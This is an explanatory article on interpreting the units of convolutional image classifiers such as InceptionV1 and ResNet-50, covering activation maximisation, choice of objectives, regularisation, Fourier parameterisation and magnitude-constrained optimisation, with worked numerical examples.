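# Finding out what the units of a convolutional image classifier detect: activation maximisation, attribute dictionaries and probes

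## What a unit is and what it takes to explain one

A convolutional neural network is a computer program, used mostly on images, that applies many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which are set by training on examples. A convolutional image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". ImageNet, the standard data set for research on these programs, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. To get from the picture to the scores, the network computes thousands of intermediate quantities, the outputs of its units, and no programmer chose what any of them should measure. Activation maximisation is one method for finding out what a unit detects. An optimiser keeps the weights fixed and alters an image until the unit responds strongly, and a person then studies the image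 for clues.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer processes such grids with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often 3 by 3. The filter slides over the image. At each stop every weight multiplies the number beneath it, and the layer adds up the products, a procedure that Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, set out in detail. (Signal-processing engineers would call this cross-correlation. The distinction stops mattering once training sets the weights.)

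Here is one filter, a patch of a grey image, and the result:

```
 Filter           Patch                Output

-1  0  1      1  1  5  5  2         12  12  -9
-1  0  1      1  1  5  5  2          8   8  -6
-1  0  1      1  1  5  5  2
              1  1  1  1  1
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers the values 1, 1, 5 in each of three rows. Each row contributes −1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 4, so the three rows sum to 12. The output is large where brightness rises from left to right and negative where it falls. The layer then adds a constant, the bias (zero here), and applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is 12, 12, 0 in the top row and 8, 8, 0 in the bottom row. This grid is the filter's activation map, which shows where the patch has a vertical edge from dark to bright.

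A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. A channel is one filter applied at every position with the same weights, so it tests for one pattern across the whole image. The single number at one position, such as the 12 in the corner, is the activation of one neuron. "Unit" can mean either the neuron or the whole channel. Beyond the first layer, a filter reads the stack of maps from the layer before, so it also has depth. A 3 by 3 filter that reads 96 maps, for example, has 864 weights. Nobody can see a pattern in those 864 numbers as they can in the edge filter above, which is much of the reason for synthesising images instead.

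Two further operations, striding and pooling, shrink the maps. A filter's stride is the number of pixels it moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the example above would keep only the 12 and the −9 of its top row. Pooling slides a window over a map and keeps one number at each position, usually the maximum or the average. For an input i pixels wide, a filter k wide, a stride s and a border of p zeros on each side, the output width is ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, the patch is 5 wide and the filter 3, with a stride of 1 and no border, so the output is 3 wide.

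A neuron's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its value, and it grows with the depth of the layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives its width for a network without branches. The width is 1 plus, for each layer, (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where k is the width of the layer's filter or pooling window. A 7 by 7 filter with stride 2 followed by 3 by 3 pooling gives 1 + 6 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. At the end of ResNet-50, a network described below, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel input.

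The theoretical receptive field is larger than the region that matters in practice. Pixels near the centre can affect the neuron through more paths, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence follows a bell curve which fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Pixels outside the theoretical field have no influence at all, so optimising an image for a single neuron in an early layer changes only a small patch and leaves the background untouched.

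The last stage turns maps into class scores. In both of the networks introduced below, average pooling reduces each final channel to one number, and a linear layer computes for each class c

logit(c) = b(c) + w(c,1) a(1) + w(c,2) a(2) + … + w(c,n) a(n),

where a(1) to a(n) are the pooled channel activations, w(c,1) to w(c,n) are the weights for that class and b(c) is its bias. The result is the class's logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. A final function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so a class can gain probability simply because the logits of its rivals fall.

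### InceptionV1 and ResNet-50

Most work on individual units concerns two networks. One is GoogLeNet, now usually called InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It is 22 layers deep and consists mainly of nine modules. Each module applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters and a pooling path to the same input and stacks the outputs. Researchers identify a unit by module and number, so 4e:55 is channel 55 of module 4e. That module has 832 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, or 163,072 neurons. Together, the nine modules output 5,488 channels. A textbook chapter, *Learned Features*, estimates that a few pictures for each channel would come to more than 50,000 images.

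He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet-50 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They had noticed that adding layers to an ordinary network could make it worse. A 34-layer version misclassified 28.54 per cent of validation images, against 27.94 per cent for an 18-layer one. To fix this, they used shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent. Shortcuts complicate the notion of a unit because, after the addition, a channel's value combines the block's input with what the block computed. Anyone who reports on a ResNet unit therefore has to specify at which point they measured it.

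The evidence that findings on these two networks carry over to others is limited. In *Zoom In*, a study mainly of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also found units for curves in AlexNet, VGG19 and a later ResNet, but they call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only a couple of simple features from early layers. According to *Learned Features*, the number of units that match a human concept depends on the architecture, the training data and, slightly, the random numbers with which training begins. In one case, further training on a new task turned a dog detector into a waterfall detector.

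Researchers also disagree about how much it matters whether the same mechanisms recur across similar networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review mostly about language models, treats this recurrence as a fundamental premise, without which interpretability research would be practically doomed. Olah and colleagues think the research could continue without it, but that researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models. Until someone does the comparison, it seems safest to read a claim about a complex unit in InceptionV1 as a claim about that trained network only.

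### Response, representation and use

Suppose an image optimised to activate a unit is full of cat faces. A researcher might report that the unit responds to cat faces, that it represents cat faces, or that the network uses it to decide that a picture shows a cat. Writers often move from one of these claims to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

A unit responds to X if putting X into the image raises the unit's activation. The evidence is a set of images and the activations they produce. Photographs alone can mislead because things occur together in them. If every photograph that strongly activates a unit shows a dog with a tennis ball, either the dog or the ball could be responsible. Optimised images help here because, as Olah and colleagues point out, they contain only what raised the unit's activation.

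A few images that strongly activate a unit are weak evidence of what it detects. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the top examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary combination of units. They also cite an experiment on a language model in which people assigned very different meanings to the same combination, depending on which data set the examples came from. A claim about what a unit responds to should therefore also draw on images that activate it moderately or not at all, including some that contain the feature it supposedly detects.

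Whether a unit represents X depends on the opposite inference, from the activation back to the image. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and "represents" is no better defined. A workable reading is that a unit represents X if one can tell from its activation whether X is present. This requires more than responding to X. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, but also to cat legs and the fronts of cars, so one cannot tell from a high activation which of them is in the image.

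Correlated features cause a similar problem, because a unit that detects fur will be active for most dogs without being a dog detector. To show that a unit represents X, an investigator needs images that contain X without the features that usually accompany it, and images that contain those features without X, such as dogs without visible fur and fur without dogs. A probe is a classifier that an investigator trains on a layer's activations to detect a labelled attribute. It addresses the same question for many units at once and needs the same kind of test images.

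Neither kind of evidence shows how the rest of the network uses the unit. An optimised image establishes a causal link from the pixels to the unit, but not from the unit to the network's output. To show that the network uses the unit to decide Y, an investigator has to change the unit's activation and see how the score for Y responds. Setting the activation to zero or overwriting it for this purpose is called ablation.

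In the final layer, a channel's contribution to a class logit is its pooled activation multiplied by its weight for that class. Suppose a channel has a pooled activation of 6, a weight of 0.5 for "tabby cat" and a weight of 0 for "sports car". Ablating the channel by setting it to zero lowers the tabby logit by 3 and leaves the sports car logit unchanged, however strongly the channel responds to cars. The effect of a unit in an earlier layer passes through further filters and ReLUs, so the investigator must rerun the remaining layers with the altered value to measure it.

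Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output. Interventions have problems too, because they can push a network into states that never arose in training and so cause unusual behaviour. They are still the right type of evidence, because they test whether the network uses a unit, and only that claim is about mechanism.

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 show how much work it takes to support an account of a unit well. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain channels in module 3b detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Four rest on images: optimised pictures, ImageNet photographs at strong and moderate activations, artificially drawn curves, and photographs that gradually stop activating one detector and start activating its neighbour as they are rotated. Two rest on how the channels are built. The weights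 that feed them form a readable procedure for finding curves, and weights set by hand on the same plan largely reproduce their behaviour. The seventh is that later units for circles and spirals take these channels as inputs. The researchers concede that some rare second stimulus might also activate the channels. Their evidence for what the channels respond to is strong, but their evidence for how the network uses them extends only to the units that take them as inputs, not to any class score.

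### Polysemantic units, directions and superposition

A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as 4e:55, is polysemantic. A unit can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. For example, dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right are two cases of the same thing, so a unit that responds to both doesn't qualify. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent mixing is real, but even the possibility raises the question of whether single units are the right objects to explain.

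The main alternative is the direction, a weighted combination of a layer's channels. An investigator picks a weight for each channel, multiplies each channel's activation by its weight, adds the results, and treats the sum as the activation of a candidate feature. It is called a direction because n weights define a direction in n-dimensional space. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

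Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. For example, two channels, A and B, can represent three features if a cat activates A, a dog activates B, and a car activates both, each time with a value of 1. The next layer can still separate the three because A − B is positive only for a cat, B − A only for a dog, and A + B − 1 only for a car. But when a cat and a dog appear together, the two channels hold the same values that a car would produce, so the scheme is useful only if the features seldom coincide.

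Olah and colleagues describe something close to this in InceptionV1, where module 4c contains a clean car detector and the next module spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. A large layer has far more room for such sharing because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of channels. Sharkey and colleagues consider it still unclear whether superposition is literally true of trained networks or only a useful way to think about them.

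These distinctions suggest an order of work. An investigator first chooses a unit or direction and writes down the quantity to maximise, then produces an image that a person can interpret, and then removes repeated patterns and other artefacts that would otherwise be mistaken for something the unit detects. One image can show only part of what activates a unit, so the next task is to cover the rest. These steps concern response. Pairing units with named attributes in a dictionary, learning a sparse dictionary (a set of directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild any one pattern of activations) and training probes all concern representation. Tracing a unit's effect through the later layers to the logits concerns use. The last step is to test whether the pictures can be trusted, partly by checking whether people who have seen them can predict how a unit will respond to a new image.

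## Choosing the target and writing the objective

Searching a data set and synthesising an image both require a number by which to rank images, called the target and written f(x) for an image x. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a widely used guide to the method, lists five choices of target, and an arbitrary direction is a sixth. In the table, h(i,j,k) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, h(i,j) is the list of all channel activations at that position, and v is a list of weights, one per channel.

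| Target | f(x) | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | h(i,j,k) | What pattern does this filter detect at one place? |
| Channel | h(i,j,k) summed over all positions | What pattern or texture does this filter detect anywhere in the image? |
| Layer | The sum of the squares of all the layer's activations | What does the layer as a whole respond to? |
| Class logit | logit(c) | What counts as evidence for class c? |
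| Class probability | softmax of logit(c) | What sets class c apart from the other classes? |
| Direction | h(i,j) · v | What does this combination of channels detect? |

A neuron target suits questions about the shape of a single pattern. The neuron should be near the centre of the grid, because one at the border also receives the zeros padded around the image. A channel target rewards the pattern wherever it occurs, so it works well for textures but tends to fill the image with copies. The layer target, known as DeepDream, is the least specific. Its objective squares the activations, which gives extra weight to those that are already large, so the optimiser exaggerates whatever the starting image contains.

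Recent studies use several of these targets and some variants. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses the class logit for classifiers of tissue images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) sums the activations of several neurons that contribute to a prediction, which is equivalent to using a direction whose weights are all 1 or 0. *SALVE* (2025) uses a feature computed by a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a sparse dictionary. The optimisation is much the same in every case, because any number that changes smoothly enough with the pixels can be the target.

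### Real images first

For any of these targets, the sensible first step is to run a large set of real images through the network, record f(x) for each, and look at images from several levels of activation. These photographs are like the ones the network was trained on and may be quite varied, whereas an optimiser usually returns one extreme example. The recorded values also help the investigator judge synthesised images. If a synthesised image activates the unit less than the best photograph does, the optimiser has probably failed. If it activates the unit many times more, the image lies outside the range in which the unit normally works, and the investigator should interpret it with more caution.

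*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the computation required as a drawback of searching a dataset for images that activate a unit. That is fair for a single unit but not for a whole network, because one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images can score every channel at once, while an optimiser has to start again for each. At 1,000 steps per image, the number Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, the 5,488 module outputs of InceptionV1 would take about 5.5 million steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. On these figures, searching takes less computation than optimising once there are more than roughly a thousand units.

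The better objections to searching a data set for the images that most activate a unit concern what the search can show. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that an investigator has to decide how many top images to keep and how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of an image causes the high activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. Zhu and Cangelosi add that the data set may not contain the input that a unit responds to most.

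Synthesis helps most with finding which part of an image causes a unit's response. An optimiser changes each pixel according to its effect on the activation. If only the tennis ball affects the activation, then drawing the dog as well would not increase it. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation therefore separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

A cause of the activation need not be part of the object. If training has made a sheep detector sensitive to grass, grass will correctly appear in the synthesised image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) reports a similar effect in InceptionV1. It estimates how combinations of activations affect the class logits, and finds that some combinations that look like open water, with no animal visible, support classes such as "starfish" and "sea lion". The synthesised image also isolates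 these causes only if its content comes from the network. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that when the optimiser uses a strong image prior (a built-in preference for natural-looking images), nobody can be sure whether a feature comes from the prior or from the network.

### The optimisation problem

Activation maximisation looks for the image

x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ ≤ r.

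"Argmax" means the x for which f(x) is largest, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The average training image is subtracted from each image, so pixel values can be negative, and an image of zeros is a featureless grey or close to it. Without a limit on x, the optimiser could often raise the activation indefinitely by increasing the contrast.

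For most units no formula gives x*, so the optimiser approaches it in steps. It starts from an image of random noise and computes the gradient ∇f(x), which contains one number per pixel, the rate at which f changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients for training, computes this too. The optimiser then moves the image a little way along the gradient,

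x ← x + η ∇f(x),

where η is the step size, and if the norm now exceeds r, it scales the image back down. It repeats this until f(x) stops rising.

Erhan and colleagues stated the problem in almost this form, but fixed the norm at ρ instead of limiting it to r. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples. They maximised the unit's weighted sum before the non-linear function, a choice that can matter a great deal for a unit with a ReLU. If the sum is negative for the starting image, the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to the pixels leave it there, so the gradient of the output is zero and the optimiser can't use it to improve the image.

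"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" tested activation maximisation on two kinds of network trained without labels, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. For units in the third layer, most runs from nine different random images arrived at roughly the same pattern. The researchers also fed each unit's optimised pattern back into the network, which is still a check worth making, and found that it mostly activated that unit more than the others. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the optimiser no longer converged on a single image, and they suspected that the method had worked so well before because the images were small. InceptionV1 takes images 224 pixels wide, so different starting images are likely to give different results.

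The step to image classifiers came with Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Labels made choosing a target easier, because in a classifier each output neuron belongs to a known class. They maximised the class logit minus a penalty,

logit(c) − λ‖x‖²,

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. The pictures were recognisable, and a single one often combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

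Later researchers mostly kept this formulation and changed the constraints. The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) traces the method from Erhan and colleagues, through work at Google on an Inception network, to optimisers that adjust the input of an image-generating network instead of the pixels. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi used the same gradient step as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, but applied it to the image's Fourier coefficients.

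### A linear unit and the copy of its weights

For one kind of unit, the problem has an exact solution. Suppose f(x) = w · x, where w is the list of the unit's weights and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A neuron in the first layer works like this before its ReLU, apart from the bias, which adds the same amount for every image and so doesn't affect which image is best. The dot product can also be written as

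w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and x. The cosine is at most 1, and reaches 1 only when x points in the same direction as w. With ‖x‖ limited to r, the best image is therefore x* = r w / ‖w‖, and its activation is r‖w‖.

The filter w = [−1, 2, −1] detects a thin bright line. Its norm is √(1 + 4 + 1) = √6, or about 2.45. With r = 1, the best image is [−0.41, 0.82, −0.41], which has the same pattern as the weights at lower contrast and gives an activation of about 2.45. The gradient of w · x is w for every image, so each step of gradient ascent adds a small multiple of w, and the sum of these steps eventually outweighs the starting noise.

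The network's parameters leave their pattern in the optimised image, an effect that can be described as "parameter imprinting", though no established method appears to have that name. The existing method called weight imprinting does the reverse, copying activations from example images into a classifier's final layer, as in *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* (2017).

Even in the linear case, the image depends partly on the constraint. The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used gives x* = w / (2λ), which is again a copy of the weights, with λ setting the contrast. If the only constraint is instead that every pixel must lie between −1 and 1, each pixel takes the limit that matches the sign of its weight, so the best image is [−1, 1, −1], with an activation of 4. This image preserves the signs of the weights but no longer shows that the middle weight is twice as large as the others.

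The choice between neuron and channel also matters. Suppose the filter [−1, 2, −1] slides along a row of pixels and the target is the sum of its outputs before the ReLU. Each pixel away from the ends counts once with weight 2 and twice with weight −1, so its contributions cancel and its gradient is zero. If the outputs are summed after the ReLU instead, the negative ones no longer cancel the positive ones, and with pixels between −1 and 1 the best row alternates between bright and dark. With the same weights, the neuron target gives one bright line and the channel target gives stripes. So the advice to optimise the value before the ReLU is sound for a neuron but can fail for a channel.

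The exact solution for a first-layer neuron is useful for checking software. One can run the whole procedure on the neuron, with only the norm constrained, and compare the result with the filter, whose weights one can display directly. If they don't match, there is a mistake in the code or the optimiser needs more steps.

### Why deeper units give no direct copy

A unit in the second layer has no weights on pixels, only on the outputs of first-layer units. One might try to get round this by adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight in the second-layer unit. But this ignores the ReLU in between. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the outputs of two first-layer units, one with the filter w from above and the other with −w:

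f(x) = ReLU(w · x) + ReLU(−w · x).

The unit responds equally to a bright line on a dark background and a dark line on a bright one. There are two best images, w / ‖w‖ and its negative, each with an activation of 2.45, and which one the optimiser finds depends on the noise it starts from. The two filters add up to zero, so their sum would wrongly suggest that the best image is blank.

In general, the gradient for such a unit is the weighted sum of the first-layer filters whose ReLUs are active for the current image. This sum changes as changes to the image switch ReLUs on or off. Simonyan and colleagues similarly note that a deep network's class score is approximately linear only near a particular image. A unit ten layers up depends on which of many thousands of ReLUs are active, and on pooling windows that pass on only their largest value.

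Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with adding up filters on second-layer units. The summed filters seemed to recover only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found, and they were less sharp. The researchers judged this by eye because they had no objective measure.

A weaker form of imprinting remains at any depth. The gradient always reaches the pixels through the first layer, so each plain gradient step adds a combination of first-layer filters at various positions. The finished image consists of the starting noise and these filters, in an arrangement that depends on all the layers between the pixels and the target. The arrangement is informative because some of it reflects what the unit detects, but some may reflect only the spacing at which the filters are applied, which is one source of the artefacts that later have to be removed.

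### Logits and probabilities

To visualise a class, an investigator can maximise either its logit or its probability. Most choose the logit because, as Simonyan and colleagues noted in 2013, an optimiser can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of others. If a three-class classifier gives logits of 4 for "tabby cat", 4 for "lynx" and 0 for "sports car", the probability of "tabby cat" is just under 50 per cent. If the optimiser then removes whatever looks like a lynx and lowers the "lynx" logit to 0, the probability of "tabby cat" rises to about 96 per cent, although the image contains no more evidence of a tabby than before.

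The gradient of the logarithm of the probability p(c) shows how the effort is divided:

∇ log p(c) = (1 − p(c)) ∇logit(c) − Σ p(j) ∇logit(j),

where the sum runs over all the other classes j. In the example, almost exactly half the weight goes to adding tabby and half to removing lynx. Both parts shrink as p(c) approaches 1, so the optimiser loses its incentive to improve an image that the network already classifies with confidence.

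Simonyan and colleagues found that images optimised for the probability were not visually prominent, and *Feature Visualization* likewise reports better images from logits. Both are judgements from experience. *Feature Visualization* suggests an alternative explanation, that the softmax is just harder to optimise through. One reason could be that the gradient of p(c) is p(c) times the expression above, which makes it a thousand times smaller when 1,000 classes are equally likely. Working with the logarithm removes this factor, but *Feature Visualization* reports no clear improvement from doing so, so small gradients are probably not the full explanation. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still describes the reason as unclear.

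The probability is still the right target for some questions, such as what distinguishes a tabby from a lynx, because it includes the rival classes in the objective. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) maximise the log-probability in their tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, and note that with only a norm penalty the images are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. *Feature Visualization* adds that probabilities work well when a generative model keeps the image realistic.

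Logits also have a weakness as targets, because maximising one does not keep the others low. An image optimised for the "tabby cat" logit may produce an even higher "lynx" logit, and the network would then classify it as a lynx. Anyone who publishes an image optimised for a logit should also report its class probabilities.

### Objectives for a direction

The obvious target for a direction v is the dot product h · v, where h is the list of channel activations at one position. It grows both when h turns towards v and when h simply gets longer. Cosine similarity, which is h · v divided by ‖h‖‖v‖, depends on the angle alone. Suppose a layer has two channels and v = (1, 1), so that the feature of interest activates both equally:

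| h | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Dot product × cosine² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.71 | 5 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The dot product ranks (10, 0) first, though only one of the two channels is active. The summed target in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* carries the same risk, since one very active neuron can account for most of the total. Cosine similarity avoids this but cannot distinguish (3, 3) from (0.1, 0.1), even though the second response may be too weak to mean anything.

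*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines the two in the objective

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which equals the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine. A larger n puts more emphasis on the angle. In the example, n = 1 still ranks (10, 0) first, with 7.1 against 6, while n = 2 gives the order in the last column. If n is odd, an h that points directly away from v also scores highly, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the software has to stop the cosine from going below zero. The article calls the combination helpful but reports no measurements to support a particular n.

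*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the angle alone. It maximises (h · v) / ‖h‖, which is cosine similarity apart from a constant factor, for directions associated with concepts such as "boat" and "horse". On its own, this often produced fine-grained noise, but randomly rotating, scaling and cropping the image between steps led to interpretable pictures. The cosine may not have caused the noise, because Zhu and Cangelosi describe the same noise when they maximise ordinary activations pixel by pixel.

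For a single channel, the dot product is just the channel's activation, so it can be high regardless of the other channels. Cosine similarity is high only if the other channels at that position are nearly inactive. It therefore favours images that activate this channel and little else, which may be quite unlike the photographs that normally activate it. To find out what a channel responds to, an investigator should maximise its activation and use cosine similarity only for directions in which the balance between channels matters.

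## Producing a readable image

Plain gradient ascent raises the activation of almost any unit in a deep network, but the image still looks like the noise it started from. *Feature Visualization* compares the result to an optical illusion for the network, full of meaningless fine-grained patterns that the network responds to strongly. If the optimiser runs long enough, some of what the unit detects appears, but the patterns still dominate. To get an image that a person can read, the investigator has to add a preference for such images to the optimisation, and every known way of doing so has a drawback.

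### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency (how many times it rises and falls across the image), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). A clear sky is almost all low frequencies, while a pattern that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next has the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. Most of the energy in photographs is in the low frequencies.

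The target f(x) does not favour low frequencies. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and f is roughly linear for small changes to them. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each has a gradient of only 0.01, positive or negative. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, though a person would hardly see the difference. The changes add up even if they don't form a shape. Adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that change a network's output, exploit the same weakness.

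*Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but suggests that strided convolutions and pooling may cause them by leaving a fine grid in the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, give a more general reason. Training shapes a network's behaviour only on natural images, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and leaves it essentially "unspecified" on the rest.

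### Penalties and blurring

One remedy is to subtract penalties from the target:

f(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂ TV(x).

The L2 penalty, ‖x‖², limits contrast. TV(x) is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The rows 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1 both have a squared norm of 3, so the L2 penalty is the same for both. The total variation is 5 for the alternating row and 1 for the single edge, so this penalty discourages fine patterns more than single edges.

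Some versions of the total variation penalty square the differences between neighbouring pixels before adding them up. A gradual ramp, 0 0.2 0.4 0.6 0.8 1, has the same total variation as a single edge from 0 to 1. With squared differences, the ramp's penalty is 0.2 and the edge's is 1, so the optimiser tends to turn edges into ramps. Both penalties are still in use, and *SALVE* combines them with random transformations of the image.

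The investigator has to choose the λ values, and no penalty can separate noise from fine detail that the unit detects. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that methods of this kind suppress genuine edges. The problem would be worse for some units than others. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units that respond where fine texture on one side meets smooth areas on the other, and a strong penalty would erase the fine texture.

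Blurring removes fine detail directly. After each step, the software replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

x ← G ∗ (x + η ∇f(x)),

where G is a small grid of weights that slides over the image. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along a row, a single blur completely removes a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A wave 8 pixels long keeps 85 per cent of its strength, and after ten blurs only about a fifth. A wave 64 pixels long still has 98 per cent after ten. Detail therefore survives only if the gradient rebuilds it as fast as the blur removes it.

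Blurring the image fades edges along with noise. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it mostly averages pixels of similar brightness. Another option is to reduce high frequencies in the gradient rather than in the image. According to Fel and colleagues, this stops fine detail from building up by accident but still lets it appear if successive gradients consistently reinforce it.

### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

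The next remedy requires the image to activate the unit even after small random changes:

x* = argmax E[f(τ(x))],

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average over all of them. In practice the optimiser draws a new transformation at each step. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so over many steps its gradients cancel. An eye 30 pixels wide hardly changes, and its gradients add up.

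The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and then crops off the padding. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested random shifts on the "tree frog" class of AlexNet, an early classifier, and got larger and crisper structures.

Deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and Fel and colleagues report that on modern architectures the approach fails no matter how many are applied. The transformations can also hide how selective a unit is. If a unit responds only to lines within a few degrees of vertical, rotating the image by up to 15 degrees during optimisation will favour a pattern that still activates the unit when tilted, which may not be the thin upright line that activates it most.

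### Fourier parameterisation and decorrelated colours

Instead of changing pixels, the optimiser can change the strengths and positions of the waves:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

Here z is the list of Fourier coefficients that the optimiser adjusts, w contains a weight for each frequency, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and F⁻¹ adds up the waves to make an image. The weights usually fall as the frequency rises, for example as 1/frequency.

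The parameterisation can still produce every image, but it changes how fast each wave grows. In plain gradient ascent, the weight multiplies each wave's update twice, once when the gradient passes back to z and once when z becomes pixels. For equal gradients, a wave with 50 cycles across the image therefore grows 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. In optimisation, this kind of rescaling is called preconditioning.

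In photographs, the red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together. *Feature visualisation More!*, a blog post on the technique, explains that Lucid, the software library behind *Feature Visualization*, therefore optimises colours along three uncorrelated axes. Lucid gets these axes by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ImageNet. It then converts the result back to red, green and blue. If each axis is scaled by how much photographs vary along it, the optimiser takes large steps in overall brightness and small steps towards garish colours.

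*Feature Visualization* found that images looked better and developed faster with this parameterisation, but notes that a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings. It leaves open whether the parameterisation only speeds up the search or also changes which image the search finds. Images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that the optimiser is moving slowly and has not converged. Yet with all other remedies switched off, the parameterisation still seems to reduce high frequencies. The number of steps therefore affects how the image looks, since a short run gives fine detail less time to develop.

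### Fixing the magnitudes and optimising the phase

Images optimised on deep enough networks still contain strong high frequencies, even with the Fourier parameterisation. Fel and colleagues used this parameterisation to optimise ten images for each ImageNet class on a vision transformer, an image network not built from convolutions. On average, the images had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, whereas images made for older networks such as VGG did not.

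Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), turns the preference for low frequencies into a fixed rule. It writes each Fourier coefficient as r·exp(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. It sets r to the average magnitude over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))].

MACO varies the phase and fixes the magnitudes because experiments on human vision indicate that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It needs no λ and has half as many variables to optimise. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm of the image, so MACO in effect imposes the norm constraint of Erhan and colleagues separately at every frequency. Its only random transformations are crops that keep about a quarter of the image and noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. The published runs took 256 steps.

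Fel and colleagues compared 500 MACO class images per network with images from the Fourier method. For a ResNet, VGG16 assigned 90 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, against 20 per cent of the Fourier images, and five other networks also showed large gaps. The FID scores, which measure the distance between generated and real images, were much closer, at 313 and 318 (lower is better). FID is weaker evidence because MACO builds in one of the properties of real images. That property explains the recognition results less easily, though images that look more like photographs would probably also be easier for other networks to classify.

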